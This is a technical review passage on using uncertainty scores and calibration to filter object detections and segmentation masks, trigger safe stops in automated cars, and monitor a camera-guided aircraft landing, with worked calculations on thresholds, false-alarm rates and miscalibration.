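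The size of the uncertainty also matters in the formula for $s$, which multiplies the other scores by one minus the uncertainty. Suppose box A has a combined object and class score of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.4, while box B has 0.6 and 0.1. Their final scores are 0.48 and 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only B. Dividing both uncertainties by ten doesn't change which box is more uncertain, but it changes the final scores to 0.77 and 0.59, so no threshold can keep B and remove A. An engineer who combines scores therefore has to get their relative sizes right, for example by fitting a weight for each on validation data.

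### How well calibrated the boxes are

Later studies measured the calibration of detectors like this one. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained several versions of the detector RetinaNet on BDD and tested them on cars and people in BDD, KITTI and a third driving dataset, Lyft.

The class scores had higher calibration error on KITTI and Lyft than on BDD, by similar amounts. But they separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI than on BDD, and worse on Lyft. Feng and colleagues measured this separation with the minimum uncertainty error, which is the average of the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong ones accepted, at the threshold that makes this average lowest. An engineer could not have predicted from the calibration error alone that a filter would work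 better on one new dataset and worse on the other.

Two methods' box uncertainties scored well on calibration error but badly on negative log-likelihood, the usual training objective for predicted variances. Both methods estimated uncertainty from the spread of overlapping boxes instead of training the network to predict a variance. On BDD, their calibration error was about 0.04, as good as the best method's, but their negative log-likelihoods were 2,422 and 2,807, compared with 13 to 15 for the other methods.

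A few boxes whose stated uncertainty is far too low could produce this contrast. An error of $z$ standard deviations adds $z^2/2$ to the objective. If one box in 100 is off by 700 of its stated standard deviations, the average objective rises by 2,450, while the calibration error barely changes. A filter would keep these boxes because their stated uncertainty is low.

Feng and colleagues computed these box measures only for detections with an IoU of at least 0.7. The results therefore leave out the badly placed boxes that a filter is supposed to remove.

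Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, found that common detectors tend to be miscalibrated in both class confidence and box position. Recalibrating them significantly improved object tracking, in which a program follows the same object through a video. His tracker uses a Kalman filter, which combines the position it expects with the newly detected one. In one dimension, the weight on the new detection is

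$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{expected}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{expected}}+\sigma^2_{\text{detected}}}.$$

If both variances are 1, the weight is 0.5. If the detector's estimated variance is 0.25 when the true value is 1, the weight rises to 0.8 and the tracker follows a noisy detection too closely. Understating every box's variance by the same factor changes the weights but not the ranking of the boxes, so this use clearly needs calibration.

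### Self-aware object detection

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposes a broader test. A "self-aware" detector must reject images that are too unlike its training data. In the images it accepts, its detections must be accurate and their confidence calibrated, even when the images are moderately corrupted.

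To decide whether to reject an image, Oksuz and colleagues average the uncertainties of its three most confident detections, where uncertainty is one minus confidence. For Faster R-CNN trained on everyday photographs, this score identified out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.94. Adding up the uncertainties of all detections gave only 0.21, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers attribute this to the many low-confidence boxes around a few real objects. Each extra box also raises the sum, so an image with many detections can look unfamiliar.

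Averaging the top three uncertainties can also give a familiar image a high score. An image with one obvious pedestrian might have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90, which average 0.58. An empty but familiar street would score even higher. The unfamiliar images in the test contained none of the object types that the detector was meant to find, so the test partly measures whether an image contains any known objects. Oksuz and colleagues also chose the rejection threshold using validation images in which they had blacked out every labelled object.

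For single detections, they fit a separate confidence threshold for each class. Their measure of error, called LRP, covers false detections, missed objects and poor boxes:

$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}+\sum_{\text{true}}\frac{1-\mathrm{IoU}}{1-\tau}}{N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}+N_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the minimum IoU for a true detection. In the pedestrian example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves 90 true detections, 10 false ones and 10 missed pedestrians. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and the true detections have an average IoU of 0.8, LRP is (10 + 10 + 36) / 110, or about 0.51. LRP gives equal weight to a false detection and a missed pedestrian, so the threshold with the lowest LRP may be too strict for a car.

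On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the best confidence threshold was around 0.3 for the detector ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN. Each threshold left about six detections per image, so using separate thresholds made up for the detectors' different levels of confidence.

### Whether the filter needs calibrated confidence

Oksuz and colleagues argue that a detector in a safety-critical system should state a confidence that matches its performance. They object to earlier calibration measures that consider only whether a detection is correct, because two detectors can be right equally often and still place their boxes very differently. Their own measure, the localisation-aware calibration error or LaECE, is for each class

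$$\mathrm{LaECE}=\sum_j \frac{|D_j|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\bar p_j-\mathrm{precision}_j\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}_j\bigr|.$$

$D_j$ is the set of detections in confidence bin $j$, $\bar p_j$ is their average confidence, $\mathrm{precision}_j$ is the share that are true, and $\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}_j$ is the average IoU of the true ones. If 90% of the detections in a bin are true and the true ones have an average IoU of 0.8, the bin's average confidence should be 0.72.

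The next table shows the results when Oksuz and colleagues added the parts of their system to Faster R-CNN one at a time. Lower values are better in the first two columns, and higher values are better in the third, which measures how well the system decides which images to reject.

| System | LaECE | LRP | Image rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection threshold of 0.5 | 42.7% | 76.2% | 83.2% |
| Fitted detection thresholds | 41.7% | 74.8% | 83.2% |
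| Fitted thresholds and recalibration | 17.2% | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| All of these and a fitted image threshold | 17.3% | 74.9% | 87.7% |

Fitting the thresholds reduced the detection error, although calibration stayed poor. Recalibration then removed more than half of the calibration error but did not change the detection error. In a wider test with four detectors, two sets of training images and three recalibration methods, recalibration never changed the detection error (LRP) by more than 0.1 points.

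These results do not show that filtering needs calibration. They could hardly have shown it, because recalibration does not move any boxes, and if it preserves the ranking of detections within each class, a refitted threshold keeps the same ones. Recalibration raises the overall score that Oksuz and colleagues use from 36.5% to 39.1%, but only because the calibration error LaECE is one of its components.

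An engineer who calculates the threshold from the harm of each kind of error does need calibration, but a low LaECE would not be enough, because it combines the share of boxes that are true with their average IoU. A confidence of 0.45 could mean that half the boxes are true with an average IoU of 0.9, or that 90% are true with an average IoU of 0.5. The calculation needs the probability that the pedestrian is real, which is 50% in the first case and 90% in the second.

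### Removing uncertain parts of a mask

When a user clicks on an object in an image, Meta's SAM2 model produces a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. SAM2 gives the whole mask one confidence score, so the score can't show which parts are doubtful. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) adds an uncertainty score for every pixel.

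They trained two versions on the same dataset and tested both on 23 others. Bayes-SAM2 learned from ordinary images, while RUAC also learned from images whose colours and shapes a second network had distorted to make the task harder.

One test used the pixel uncertainties to clean up the masks. A mask can consist of several fragments, and the filter removed those with a high average uncertainty but always kept the largest. The cut-off was 0.3 or the 95th percentile of the uncertainty within the predicted object, whichever was higher. Mask quality is scored up to 100 and combines overlap with the true mask and accuracy along its boundary.

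| | Bayes-SAM2 | RUAC |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality before filtering | 79.87 | 81.62 |
| Average quality after filtering | 79.59 | 81.71 |
| Datasets improved / worsened | 9 / 14 | 17 / 6 |

The filter lowered the average quality of Bayes-SAM2's masks by 0.28 points and raised that of RUAC's by 0.09, both small changes. It harmed Bayes-SAM2 on 14 of the 23 datasets and helped RUAC on 17. If a filter were equally likely to help or harm each dataset, it would harm at least 14 about 20% of the time and help at least 17 about 2% of the time. The benefit to RUAC was therefore more consistent than the harm to Bayes-SAM2, though smaller on average.

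### How a weak score deletes correct regions

Removing a fragment can harm a mask more than it helps. Suppose a mask has an IoU of $J$ with the true object, and the filter removes a fragment with $r$ correct pixels and $w$ wrong ones. The shared area falls by $r$ and the total area covered falls by $w$, so the IoU rises only if

$$w\,J>r,\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w}{r+w}>\frac{1}{1+J}.$$

When the IoU, $J$, is 0.8, removing a fragment raises it only if more than about 56% of the fragment's pixels are wrong. For example, if the predicted and true regions share 800 pixels and together cover 1,000, removing 50 wrong pixels from the prediction raises the IoU to 0.84, but removing 50 correct ones lowers it to 0.75.

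Most fragments may be correct, such as the part of a dog visible on the far side of a pole. Suppose 20 of 100 equally large fragments are entirely wrong and the other 80 are correct. If the filter removes ten at random, about eight will be correct. A score somewhat correlated with error might remove four wrong fragments and six correct ones. That is twice as many wrong fragments as random removal would catch, but it still makes the masks worse on average. How strong a correlation is "sufficiently strong", as Sicking and colleagues require, therefore depends on how common errors are and how much harm a wrong deletion does.

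### What "calibration" means in the mask study

Zhou and colleagues conclude that better calibration makes the uncertainty more useful for such filters. By "calibration" they mostly mean that uncertainty is high where the model is wrong and low where it is right. Of the four measures that they compare under this name, only the ECE measures calibration in the usual sense:

| Measure | Bayes-SAM2 | RUAC |
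|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.102 | 0.092 |
| PAvPU (higher is better) | 55.4 | 63.7 |
| Error AUROC for whole masks | 0.966 | 0.971 |

The ECE differed by only 0.006. The AURC differed more, perhaps partly because RUAC's masks were more accurate.

PAvPU is the percentage of cases that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over three uncertainty thresholds. If a share $a$ of the cases is correct and a share $c$ is certain, random scores get $ac+(1-a)(1-c)$, which is 58% when 90% are correct and 60% are certain. Zhou and colleagues write that random scores would get about 50, but comparing Bayes-SAM2's 55.4 with that figure doesn't show whether it beats chance. PAvPU can also be low when the uncertainty scores rank errors well. On two of the datasets, RUAC's PAvPU was only 11 and 15, but its error AUROC for single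 pixels was above 0.7.

Across all 23 datasets, RUAC's pixel-level error AUROC averaged 0.81, and the correlation between its uncertainty and its errors averaged 0.59. Zhou and colleagues don't report these figures for Bayes-SAM2, although they would be the most relevant comparison. The error AUROC for whole masks was nearly the same for both versions, but a score can rank masks well without showing which part of a mask is wrong.

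The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty, either. The two versions drew different masks, so the filter had different fragments to remove. The effect of the minimum cut-off of 0.3 also depends on the size of the scores. If one version's uncertainties were generally lower, fewer of its fragments would exceed 0.3, even if the fragments were ranked in the same order.

A cleaner test would apply both sets of uncertainties to the same masks and fit a cut-off for each on validation data. Zhou and colleagues also trained two versions of the model, using methods called DSU and MixStyle, that had a better AURC than Bayes-SAM2 but a worse ECE. If the filter improved these versions' masks, that would suggest it benefits from better ranking even when calibration gets worse, but Zhou and colleagues report filter results only for Bayes-SAM2 and RUAC.

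## Triggering a safe stop in an automated car

An automated car can use its driving network's uncertainty to decide when to stop driving itself. The network gives each camera frame an uncertainty score, and a monitor combines the scores from the last second or so into one value. If it exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the car hands control to a driver or brakes to a stop. As in the earlier cases, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. But stopping takes time, so the scores have to rise before the car fails. Failures are also so rare that most alarms can be false even when the scores rank risk well.

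### What the alarm has to predict

An error on one frame is not a failure, because a network that steers slightly too far left can correct this a thirtieth of a second later. In a car with separate programs for perception and planning, the planner may also make up for a perception error. But small errors in the same direction on many frames can take the car off the road, even though none of them looks serious alone. *EvoEye* (2026) objects that most learned monitors use signals from individual components, which give only a partial view of how the whole car behaves.

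The alarm also has to come early enough. Suppose the car travels at speed $v$, brakes with deceleration $a$, and takes a time $t_r$ to start braking. To stop before the place where it would have failed, it needs a warning of at least

$$w=t_r+\frac{v}{2a}.$$

To stop before hitting an obstacle, a car that is travelling at 30 mph and can decelerate at 6 m/s² needs a warning at least 1.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle at that speed, if it brakes immediately by itself. If it hands over to a driver who needs two seconds to take control and brake, it needs 3.1 seconds of warning, or 4.6 seconds at 70 mph. California's regulator calls the time between the alert and the driver taking manual control "disengagement reaction time". According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), researchers expect this time to grow as test drivers come to trust the car.

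Some monitors forecast danger directly. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) uses a learned component's outputs to predict how a safety metric will change over different periods. A simpler approach treats high current uncertainty as a sign of future failure.

### Predicting failures in a simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested the simpler approach on DAVE-2, a network that steers a simulated car around a track at 30 mph using images from a front camera. It compared Monte Carlo dropout, with 2 to 128 runs per image, and ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. Both methods used the variance of the predicted steering angles as the uncertainty score.

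The test had 265 failures, in which the car left the track. They came from three sets of recorded drives: one with extreme conditions such as snow at night, one with milder rain, fog and snow, and one in sunshine with deliberately flawed driving networks. The monitor worked as follows:

1. Divide the drive into one-second windows and keep the highest uncertainty score in each.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these values from normal sunny driving.
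3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of the fitted curve, such as the 99.9th.
4. Raise an alarm in any window whose value exceeds the threshold.

With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, the monitor should raise a false alarm in one normal window out of 1,000, about once every 17 minutes. Setting the threshold requires no examples of failures and no calibration, because the threshold rises and falls with the scores. Grewal and colleagues report no measure of calibration.

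However, the threshold depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Ten minutes of normal driving contain only 600 windows, too few to check a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 directly. If high scores are more common in normal driving than the Gamma curve predicts, the car will raise more false alarms than the engineer intended.

The table shows the results one, two and three seconds before a failure, averaged over the three sets. In each cell, the first number is the share of alarms that were genuine, and the second is the share of failures that the monitor detected. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are older monitors. SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar the image is, and ThirdEye uses maps of which parts of the image affect the network most.

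| Monitor | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 39% / 98% | 38% / 95% | 34% / 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 81% / 100% | 81% / 97% | 71% / 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 84% |
| SelfOracle | 67% / 94% | 60% / 79% | 53% / 64% |
| ThirdEye | 25% / 93% | 25% / 89% | 24% / 82% |

The ensembles did best. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, well within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second, while dropout with 128 runs took 47. Failures were harder to detect three seconds ahead in mild weather, where even the ensemble of 50 detected only 70% of them, compared with all of them in extreme weather.

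The extreme-weather result may be less impressive than it looks. Uncertainty may be high throughout a snowy night, in which case the alarm is responding to the weather rather than to an approaching failure. Grewal and colleagues give contradictory accounts of where they counted false alarms, so it is unclear whether their test penalises this. In describing their method, they say they counted them in normal drives, where a monitor that only detected snow would raise no false alarms. In their results section, they say they measured the share of alarms that were genuine in abnormal conditions, which would be a harder test.

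They also chose the best percentile for each monitor from its results on the same failures, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. And their main summary score, $F_3$, gives little weight to false alarms. If $P$ is the share of alarms that are genuine and $R$ is the share of failures detected, it is

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

The ensemble of five got an $F_3$ of 87% in extreme weather, although 58% of its alarms there were false.

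It is also unclear whether the uncertainty scores reflected the driving network's own errors. The recorded drives came from earlier work. Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the dropout and ensemble scores and kept only those that could drive several laps without trouble, so the networks that produced the scores were apparently not the ones that left the track. When a car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera records unusual images, which could raise the uncertainty of any network trained on normal driving. In that case, the results would show that uncertainty can indicate when a car is in trouble, but not that a flawed network's uncertainty can indicate its own errors.

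### Later studies of driving networks

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The failure rate, which counts collisions, leaving the road and not finishing, rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. The study then fitted a logistic curve to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure. On new maps, these probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.014.

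The uncalibrated scores therefore ranked the drives well. The calibrated probabilities could help an engineer calculate a threshold by weighing the consequences of stopping against those of failing. But an average gap of 1.4 percentage points is larger than the entire failure rate of the safest group, so the probabilities may be too rough for low-risk drives. The comparison is also between whole drives, so it doesn't show how many seconds of warning a car would get.

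Ensembles also did better than dropout in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which uses uncertainty to weight a driving network's errors on recorded data. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score using dropout and 0.80 using an ensemble. This measure helps an engineer choose between networks before letting them drive, which is easier than predicting a particular failure.

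A monitor may not need the network's internal uncertainty. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict which frames would lead a planning network to a path far from the correct one. A monitor that used the network's internal signals had an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path had an AUROC of 0.924. Engineers should therefore compare an uncertainty score with simple information like this before concluding that the score adds anything.

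### Triggering a fallback when the image is unclear

Other monitors check the car's perception instead of its steering. In semantic segmentation, a network gives every pixel of the camera image a class, such as road or pedestrian. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) trained such a network on real road images taken by day or in clear weather, and used dropout to measure its uncertainty on other images. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. It was 0.68 on the daytime images and 0.74 on the clear-weather ones, so uncertainty ranked the errors about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

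They conclude from these correlations being below one that the method tends to underestimate the error. This does not follow, because a rank correlation does not depend on the size of the scores.

In a simpler experiment, Vogt and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by up to 90 degrees. The classifier's performance fell by more than 90% while its confidence fell by only 14%, so its confidence was very poorly calibrated. But the rank correlation between negated confidence and error was still about 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the dropout score. They take this as evidence against using confidence, but the correlation suggests that a suitable confidence threshold could still catch many errors.

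*Learning Uncertainty for Safety-Oriented Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Besnier, Picard and Briot, 2021) describes a monitor that triggers a fallback, such as a human takeover, when the segmentation can't meet a target accuracy. As in the image-classification case, the threshold has to limit the average error among accepted predictions, but the paper does not calculate a bound that accounts for chance variation in the validation data.

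The uncertainty score comes from a second network, the observer, which runs alongside the first. The observer learns to give outputs similar to the first network's where that network is reliable and different ones where it is unreliable, and the score measures how far the two outputs differ. The training labels come from disagreement between the first network's predictions, so no one has to label extra images.

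The test of the scores used CamVid, a set of road images, with artificial sun glare added to some. The table shows how much of the image the car could accept using each score, with 95% of the accepted pixels correct. It also shows how often the car would fall back to a safe stop if it needed to accept more than 75% of the pixels.

| Score | Accepted, ordinary | Accepted, glare | Fallback, ordinary | Fallback, glare |
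|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.0% | 1.0% | 32.6% | 82.8% |
| Dropout, 50 runs | 88.2% | 0.1% | 18.5% | 81.1% |
| Observer | 87.3% | 68.4% | 23.2% | 76.8% |

Dropout could no longer separate correct pixels from wrong ones under glare. Besnier and colleagues explain that dropout reflects gaps in the training data, while glare removes information from the image. No order-preserving recalibration could fix this, because the ranking was wrong. The observer did much better, partly because it had seen glare in training. When it was trained on images with random patches instead, its figure fell to 46.7%.

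The fallback was not run in a vehicle, and the table suggests it would be impractical with this rule. Even in ordinary conditions, the best score would trigger it on almost one image in five.

### Remaining error rate

The error rate among accepted outputs does not show how often a car will act on a wrong one, because that also depends on how many it accepts. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, therefore divide by all inputs. Their remaining error rate (RER) is the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted, and their remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share that are correct and accepted. In terms of the coverage $\phi$ and the selective risk $r$,

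$$\mathrm{RER}=\phi\,r,\qquad \mathrm{RAR}=\phi\,(1-r).$$

A car that is always in fallback has an RER of zero, but its RAR is also zero and it never drives.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute IKS tested five uncertainty scores on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, rejecting uncertain images could cut the remaining error rate (RER), the share of all images that the system accepts and misclassifies, from almost 12% to 2%. The remaining accuracy rate (RAR), the share it accepts and classifies correctly, would then fall to 75%. The system would accept 77% of the images and be wrong on 2.6% of those. It would send the other 23% to the fallback, including many it had classified correctly, which would make up more than half of that group. If a car made such decisions 30 times a second, an RER of 2% would mean 36 accepted errors a minute.

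On CIFAR-10, ensembles were the best calibrated and had the best trade-off between RER and RAR. The second-best trade-off came from learned confidence, a method in which the network has an extra output for its confidence. This output was poorly calibrated because it was often far too low for correct answers, but it still separated correct answers from errors well. The comparison isn't quite fair, because learned confidence used a larger network than the other methods.

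On German traffic signs, the softmax did surprisingly well, but its curve stopped at a higher RER than the other methods' curves. This may be partly because Henne and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.005, so the strictest was 0.995. An overconfident network can give many wrong answers a confidence above 0.995, and thresholds between that and 1 might have removed some of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

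A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be far too high for a car that makes a decision on every frame. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% produces 18 false alarms a minute.

Let $\pi$ be the share of frames that precede a failure, $h$ the share of those frames that raise an alarm, and $f$ the false-alarm rate on all other frames. The share of alarms that are genuine is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

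Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 precedes a failure, and the monitor flags 95% of these frames and 1% of the others. In 10,000 frames, it raises an average of about 0.95 genuine alarms and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%.

Real failures should be even rarer. If 1 frame in 10,000 fell in the three-second, 90-frame run-up to a failure, the car would fail every 8 hours and 20 minutes, which no one would accept on a public road.

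The same calculation applies to the one-second windows in the simulator study. If the car failed once every 8 hours and 20 minutes, a monitor with its threshold at the 99.9th percentile would raise about 30 false alarms per failure. At the 99.999th percentile, the strictest threshold that Grewal and colleagues tried, it would raise only 0.3 per failure, so about three quarters of the alarms would be genuine if the monitor still detected every failure. The high shares of genuine alarms in their table come from a test with several failures per drive, so they do not apply to a car that rarely fails.

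A score with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a simple score for predicting collisions on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The score's AUROC was 0.76, but its average precision was only 17%. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over different thresholds.

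### What smoothing can repair

A monitor can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after several uncertain frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a camera running at 30 frames per second would trigger about 18 false alarms a minute. Requiring three uncertain frames in a row would reduce that to about one every nine hours.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, however, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that after one false alarm the next frame has a 90% chance of another. The 18 false alarms a minute then come in about 1.8 runs, averaging ten frames each. Requiring three alarms in a row removes only 19% of these runs. To remove 99%, the monitor would have to wait for 45 in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds, or half of a three-second warning.

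Averaging has the same limit. If the scores of $n$ frames each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

Averaging uncertainty estimates over 30 independent frames reduces their variance to 3% of the original, but with a correlation of 0.9 between frames, 90% remains. Smoothing removes brief noise, but it can't remove a false alarm caused by a minute of unusual road surface or detect a failure if the network's uncertainty stays low beforehand.

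Grewal and colleagues took the highest score in each second, which makes the alarm more sensitive to noise because a single noisy frame can set it off. If each frame independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 26% of 30-frame windows would contain at least one frame above it. They avoided this problem by fitting the threshold to these one-second maximums, but a threshold fitted to single frames would be far too low.

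Combining frames can also change the uncertainty scores. To save computing time, Vogt and colleagues ran dropout once on each of several consecutive frames instead of several times on one frame. At 30 frames a second, the average uncertainty was 0.033 over three frames and 0.065 over nine. At the lowest frame rate, the nine-frame value rose to 0.118 because the images differed more. A faster car also sees larger changes between frames, so a threshold fitted in slow traffic could cause false alarms on a motorway even if the network made no more errors. The engineer would need a separate threshold for each range of speeds, or a correction that makes scores comparable across speeds.

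### The cost of a needless stop

A car that stops needlessly can be hit from behind or strand its passengers in a traffic lane. In the example, fewer than 1% of alarms are genuine, so stopping at each one makes sense only if a failure is more than about 105 times as harmful as a needless stop, assuming that stopping always prevents the failure.

*Centaur* (2025) tested a fallback in simulation that replaced the planned path with a cautious one when uncertainty was high. The fallback lowered the driving score for every uncertainty measure tested, and the drop was larger for measures that identified more failures. The score also rewards progress, so the drop does not prove that the cautious paths were more dangerous. The paper instead proposes briefly adjusting the network on the difficult frame, which keeps the car moving but can fail when the network is confident in a bad path.

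A car can also reserve a full stop for the highest scores. Vogt and colleagues propose that the car issue a notification at the lowest of several thresholds, slow down at the next and move to a safe state at the highest. As with a single threshold, an engineer can fit these on validation data, and needs calibrated probabilities only when calculating them from the harm each action might cause. Calibration also matters for monitors that compare the predicted size of an error with a safety limit, as in aircraft landing.

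### From simulators to roads

In the simulator studies, uncertainty can rise before many failures, often two or three seconds ahead. But Grewal and colleagues did not let the alarm stop the simulated car, and they left this and tests on physical vehicles for future work. Engineers can also use simulators to find failures to test on. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) searched around near misses in simulation and found 38% more failures than with an existing failure predictor.

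The evidence from real roads is weaker. The segmentation studies showed on real images that uncertainty can rank perception errors, but no car acted on the scores. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* used a physical platform to evaluate driving networks, not to trigger stops.

Test cars on public roads sometimes hand over control by themselves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls these events passive disengagements, in which part of the car detects a failure or a dangerous situation. Records of these events do not show how well an uncertainty score would work, since a car can detect a fault in many other ways. They also can't show whether the car would have crashed without the handover, so an engineer can't use them alone to count false alarms. A simulator can replay the same drive without the handover, if it reproduces the road accurately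 enough.

Testing the detection rate on roads would also take a long time. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 95% of failures, an engineer would need to see it detect 59 in a row. At one failure every 8 hours and 20 minutes, that takes about 490 hours of driving. If the car failed once in 10,000 hours, it would take 590,000 hours.

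## Monitoring a camera-guided aircraft landing

The systems described so far mostly compare an uncertainty score with a threshold, which an engineer can fit on validation data if the score ranks outputs well. A monitor for a camera-guided landing instead divides each apparent error by the error size the network predicted and raises an alarm if the result is too large, so the size of the predictions matters as well as their order.

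Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe such a monitor in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. A network locates the four corners of the runway in each camera image, and a second program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The researchers did not want to rely on the network's uncertainty estimates alone, because a network can be very confident and badly wrong about images unlike its training data. In one of their examples, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close.

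The landing monitor uses a check adapted from satellite navigation, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A GPS receiver must work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are enough to find these four unknowns, and any further satellite provides a check, because its signal has to agree with the position the others give. If one satellite's clock jumps, no position fits all the signals.

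### From pixels to an alarm

Each runway corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate in the image, so four corners give eight measurements. The aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves two measurements' worth of information for checking. The monitor works as follows:

1. For each of the eight coordinates, the network predicts a value $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the typical size of the error it expects.
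2. A solver finds the pose from which the real runway corners would best match the predicted ones. It gives less weight to coordinates with a large $\sigma_i$.
3. The monitor calculates where the corners would appear from that pose. The difference between $\mu_i$ and this calculated value is the residual $r_i$.
4. It divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up: $T=\sum_{i=1}^{8} r_i^2/\sigma_i^2$.
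5. It raises an alarm if $T$ exceeds a cut-off.

If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the predicted standard deviations, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

$$P(T>t)=e^{-t/2}.$$

The engineer can therefore calculate the cut-off from the false-alarm rate she will accept, without any examples of faults. The cut-off is 5.99 for a rate of 5% and 23.0 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. A follow-up, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), uses 1 in 100,000 as its limit on the false-alarm rate.

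The last step of the algorithm printed in the 2025 paper is backwards. It rejects an image when the chi-squared density at $T$ is above a threshold, but the density is highest when the corners agree. The paper's text describes the alarm correctly.

### Accuracy and calibration

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation from LARD, a public set of runway images. The three networks they tested had average errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels, compared with 1.46, 2.50 and 10.59 pixels when the same networks used a more conventional output layer. They cropped each image around the known runway, so a real system would first need another program to find the runway.

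The researchers tested the uncertainty estimates of their smallest network, a ResNet-18. A calibration curve compares the stated probability of an interval with how often the true coordinate falls inside it. The network's curve was close to the ideal diagonal, but its estimates were slightly overconfident. For safety-critical use, the researchers suggest increasing every predicted standard deviation by about 20%, which would make the network fully calibrated on the validation images.

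If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than the predicted ones, an interval that should contain 90% of the true values contains 83%. This error looks small on a calibration curve, but it has a much larger effect on an alarm that should rarely go off.

### What a wrong scale does to the alarm

Suppose a single residual has a true standard deviation of 1 pixel, and the monitor raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 1.96 predicted standard deviations. If the predicted standard deviation is correct, the false alarm rate is 5%. The table shows how this rate changes when the prediction is wrong, and how often the monitor detects a fault that shifts the residual by 4 pixels.

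| Predicted standard deviation | False alarms | 4-pixel faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels (half the true value) | 33% | 99.9% |
| 1 pixel (correct) | 5% | 98% |
| 2 pixels (double the true value) | 0.01% | 53% |

If the network makes the same mistake for every point, the ranking of points is the same in all three rows. The rank correlation between predicted deviation and actual error would then be the same for the useful monitor and the one that misses almost half of the faults.

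With all eight coordinates, the actual false-alarm rate is $\alpha^{c^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the rate the engineer set the cut-off to give and every predicted standard deviation is $c$ times the true one. Standard deviations predicted too small by a factor of 1.2 raise a 5% rate to 12.5%, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000. At one test per second, the second increase means a false alarm every 49 minutes on average instead of every 28 hours.

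The table shows that overconfidence causes extra false alarms and underconfidence hides faults. Valentin and colleagues explain this correctly, but a few sentences later they write that slight underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it keeps the monitor sensitive to faults, though with more false alarms. The 20% enlargement is still reasonable because it corrects an existing overconfidence, but enlarging the deviations further as a precaution would make the alarm less safe.

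### Refitting the cut-off

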